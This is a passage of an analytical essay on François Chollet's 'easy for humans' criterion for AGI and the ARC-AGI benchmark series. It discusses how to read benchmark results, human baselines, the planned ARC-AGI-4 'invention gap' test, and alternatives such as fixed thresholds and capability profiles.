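Chollet published this criterion on the day o3's score on the first version came out, so it can't show that the first version was always meant to be one of several. But he published it before anyone had passed ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, and replacing those two follows from the criterion.

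The criterion covers every task that anyone could devise, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A single task that ordinary people find easy and the AI can't do shows that the criterion hasn't been met, but no number of passes can show that it has, because the AI might fail the next task. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compares the test to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which experiments can refute a theory but never prove it. On this reading, the purpose of ARC-AGI is to refute claims of human-level intelligence, and even a score of 100% wouldn't prove such a claim.

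That goes too far, because a long search that finds no exceptions is still evidence. Suppose that an AI system fails 1% of the tasks that people find easy, and testers choose such tasks at random. The chance that they find no failure is

- 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 100 tasks
- 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% after 300 tasks

Passing 300 tasks in a row would be fairly good evidence that the system fails less than 1% of the tasks people find easy, but only if testers can sample from all such tasks. The ARC games are all silent grids, so results from a thousand more of them would be little evidence of whether the system can tell that a guest wants to go home.

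The result also depends on how hard people look for gaps. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop says the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test. This condition is much weaker than Chollet's, because ARC, a small nonprofit, could run out of money or good ideas while plenty of gaps remained. ARC-AGI-3 needed a game studio and hundreds of paid testers, and the next gap may cost more to find.

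It would be useful to know what share of candidate tasks designers reject because current models can already do them. Suppose designers reject 20% of the tasks that pass human testing this year and 98% a few years later. That would be better evidence that the gap between humans and models was closing than any score on the remaining tasks, provided the designers searched just as hard and as widely for tasks.

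### Easy for whom?

Chollet's criterion uses what humans find easy as the standard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defends this by arguing that the human mind is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible.

The standard is lopsided, though. A machine's ability to multiply ten-digit numbers or read a thousand papers in an hour doesn't make up for failing at something a child can do. A system might outperform people at nearly every job and still not count because it can't judge which of two chairs looks more comfortable. By the time it had no such weaknesses, it would probably be far more capable than any person. Machines could therefore meet the criterion long after most people would have said AGI had arrived.

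It would also exclude most individual people. A person with dyslexia may struggle to read a page that others find easy, and some people can't recognise their friends' faces. Almost everyone has some weakness of this kind. Someone who could do 98% of the things others find easy would have only a 13% chance of doing 100 of them without a failure (0.98¹⁰⁰). Nobody would conclude from a failure that this person lacked general intelligence.

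Patel raised a version of this objection in 2024, after suggesting that the average person would probably be mediocre at ARC. Chollet replied that average people had scored about 85%. Patel doubted that those testers were typical. He added that about half of people get some simple-looking questions on Raven's matrices wrong, even though people obviously have general intelligence. Later studies of larger groups support Patel, because they found lower averages on ARC. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, well below the 85% needed for the contest's Grand Prize.

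The best defence is to read Chollet's words literally. He wrote about when people will *know* that AGI is here, so it could arrive earlier without anyone being sure. On this reading, a machine, like a person, can fail some easy tasks and still be generally intelligent. But ARC Prize's preview page *ARC-AGI-3* states, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap a requirement for AGI, so the objection about people with ordinary weaknesses applies in full.

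### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger likewise describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was also exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further.

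This seems to depart from "easy for humans". Most people never invent anything new to the world, and no member of the public could design a better AI model in a 90-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 required such invention, a system could score low and still have ordinary human intelligence. ARC Prize would then have moved the goalposts from what most people can do to what a few exceptional people can do.

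But people also invent things on a smaller scale. Someone folds a napkin to steady a wobbly table, or changes the rules of a game so that a younger child has a chance of winning. These ideas are new to the person who has them, even if thousands of others have had them before. A test of everyday invention could still be easy for humans, and might even fit ARC-AGI-3's rule that a person should be able to pick up a game in less than a minute.

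A test of invention would be difficult to mark. In one possible game, the player has to cross a gap, and no piece is long enough to reach, but two pieces propped against each other will hold. A computer can check whether the player gets across. But an AI system could try thousands of arrangements until one works, and ARC Prize may not want to call that invention. If the task is instead to make up a game that a child would enjoy, search would help much less, but people would have to judge the results and may disagree. For either task, testers would need to know whether the idea was new to the system, which is hard when companies don't publish their training data.

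Recent mathematics makes it harder to distinguish inventing from searching. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said that AI had shown in 2026 that it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. Its examples were OpenAI's solution for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But mathematicians had been looking for that proof since 1859, and if finding it didn't require new ideas, very little human work does.

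ARC Prize could reply that a person had to state the problem first, and that machines still can't decide what to ask. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the claim on the foundation's *ARC-AGI Series* page that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". It also makes it harder to compare machines with humans, because hardly anyone has posed a problem as fruitful as the Riemann hypothesis. A fair test would measure whether a system can come up with the sort of modest questions and ideas that ordinary people have every day.

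### Fixing the threshold, or dropping the label

One way to settle the dispute would be to set a threshold in advance and keep it. People currently don't always agree on whether a version of the test has been beaten. In December 2025, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 "undefeated" because nobody had met its contest's conditions. That same month, The Decoder published a headline about the ARC benchmark's "fall" and reported that Poetiq's software had scored 75% on the public tasks, well above the average person's score.

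ARC Prize kept its Grand Prize threshold at 85% when it replaced the original puzzles, used in the 2024 contest, with the harder ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed the threshold in 2026. Even the winning side didn't treat this as the arrival of AGI. In FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Simon Frieder, who worked on the winning system with Yi-Chia Chen, says that what matters on the way to AGI is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many tasks it can solve after training.

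Setting a threshold also doesn't fix a poor definition. If researchers in 1990 had agreed to call any program that beat the world chess champion generally intelligent, they would have had to apply the label to Deep Blue. It is a mistake to keep a standard after learning that a system can meet it without the ability it was meant to test.

It would be more useful if ARC Prize said in advance what each result would be evidence of. Before releasing ARC-AGI-4, for instance, it could state what score and cost, achieved by a model with no special preparation, would persuade it that the invention gap had closed. It could still deny that such a model was AGI, but it couldn't decide afterwards that the test had never measured invention.

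Another option is to drop the single label. In *On Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at a business school, describes o3 and Gemini 2.5 as superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He doesn't know whether they were AGI, but thinks people could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's researchers go further by proposing profiles of separate abilities, which show where a system is strong or weak.

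A new test adds a line to a system's profile without replacing the earlier results. Astra's profile would show that it plays unfamiliar puzzle games more efficiently than most people, and a poor score on ARC-AGI-4 wouldn't change that. Someone would still have to choose which abilities to list, and could keep adding ones that machines lack. But readers could see what had been added and decide whether it mattered, which is harder when the only question is whether a system is AGI.
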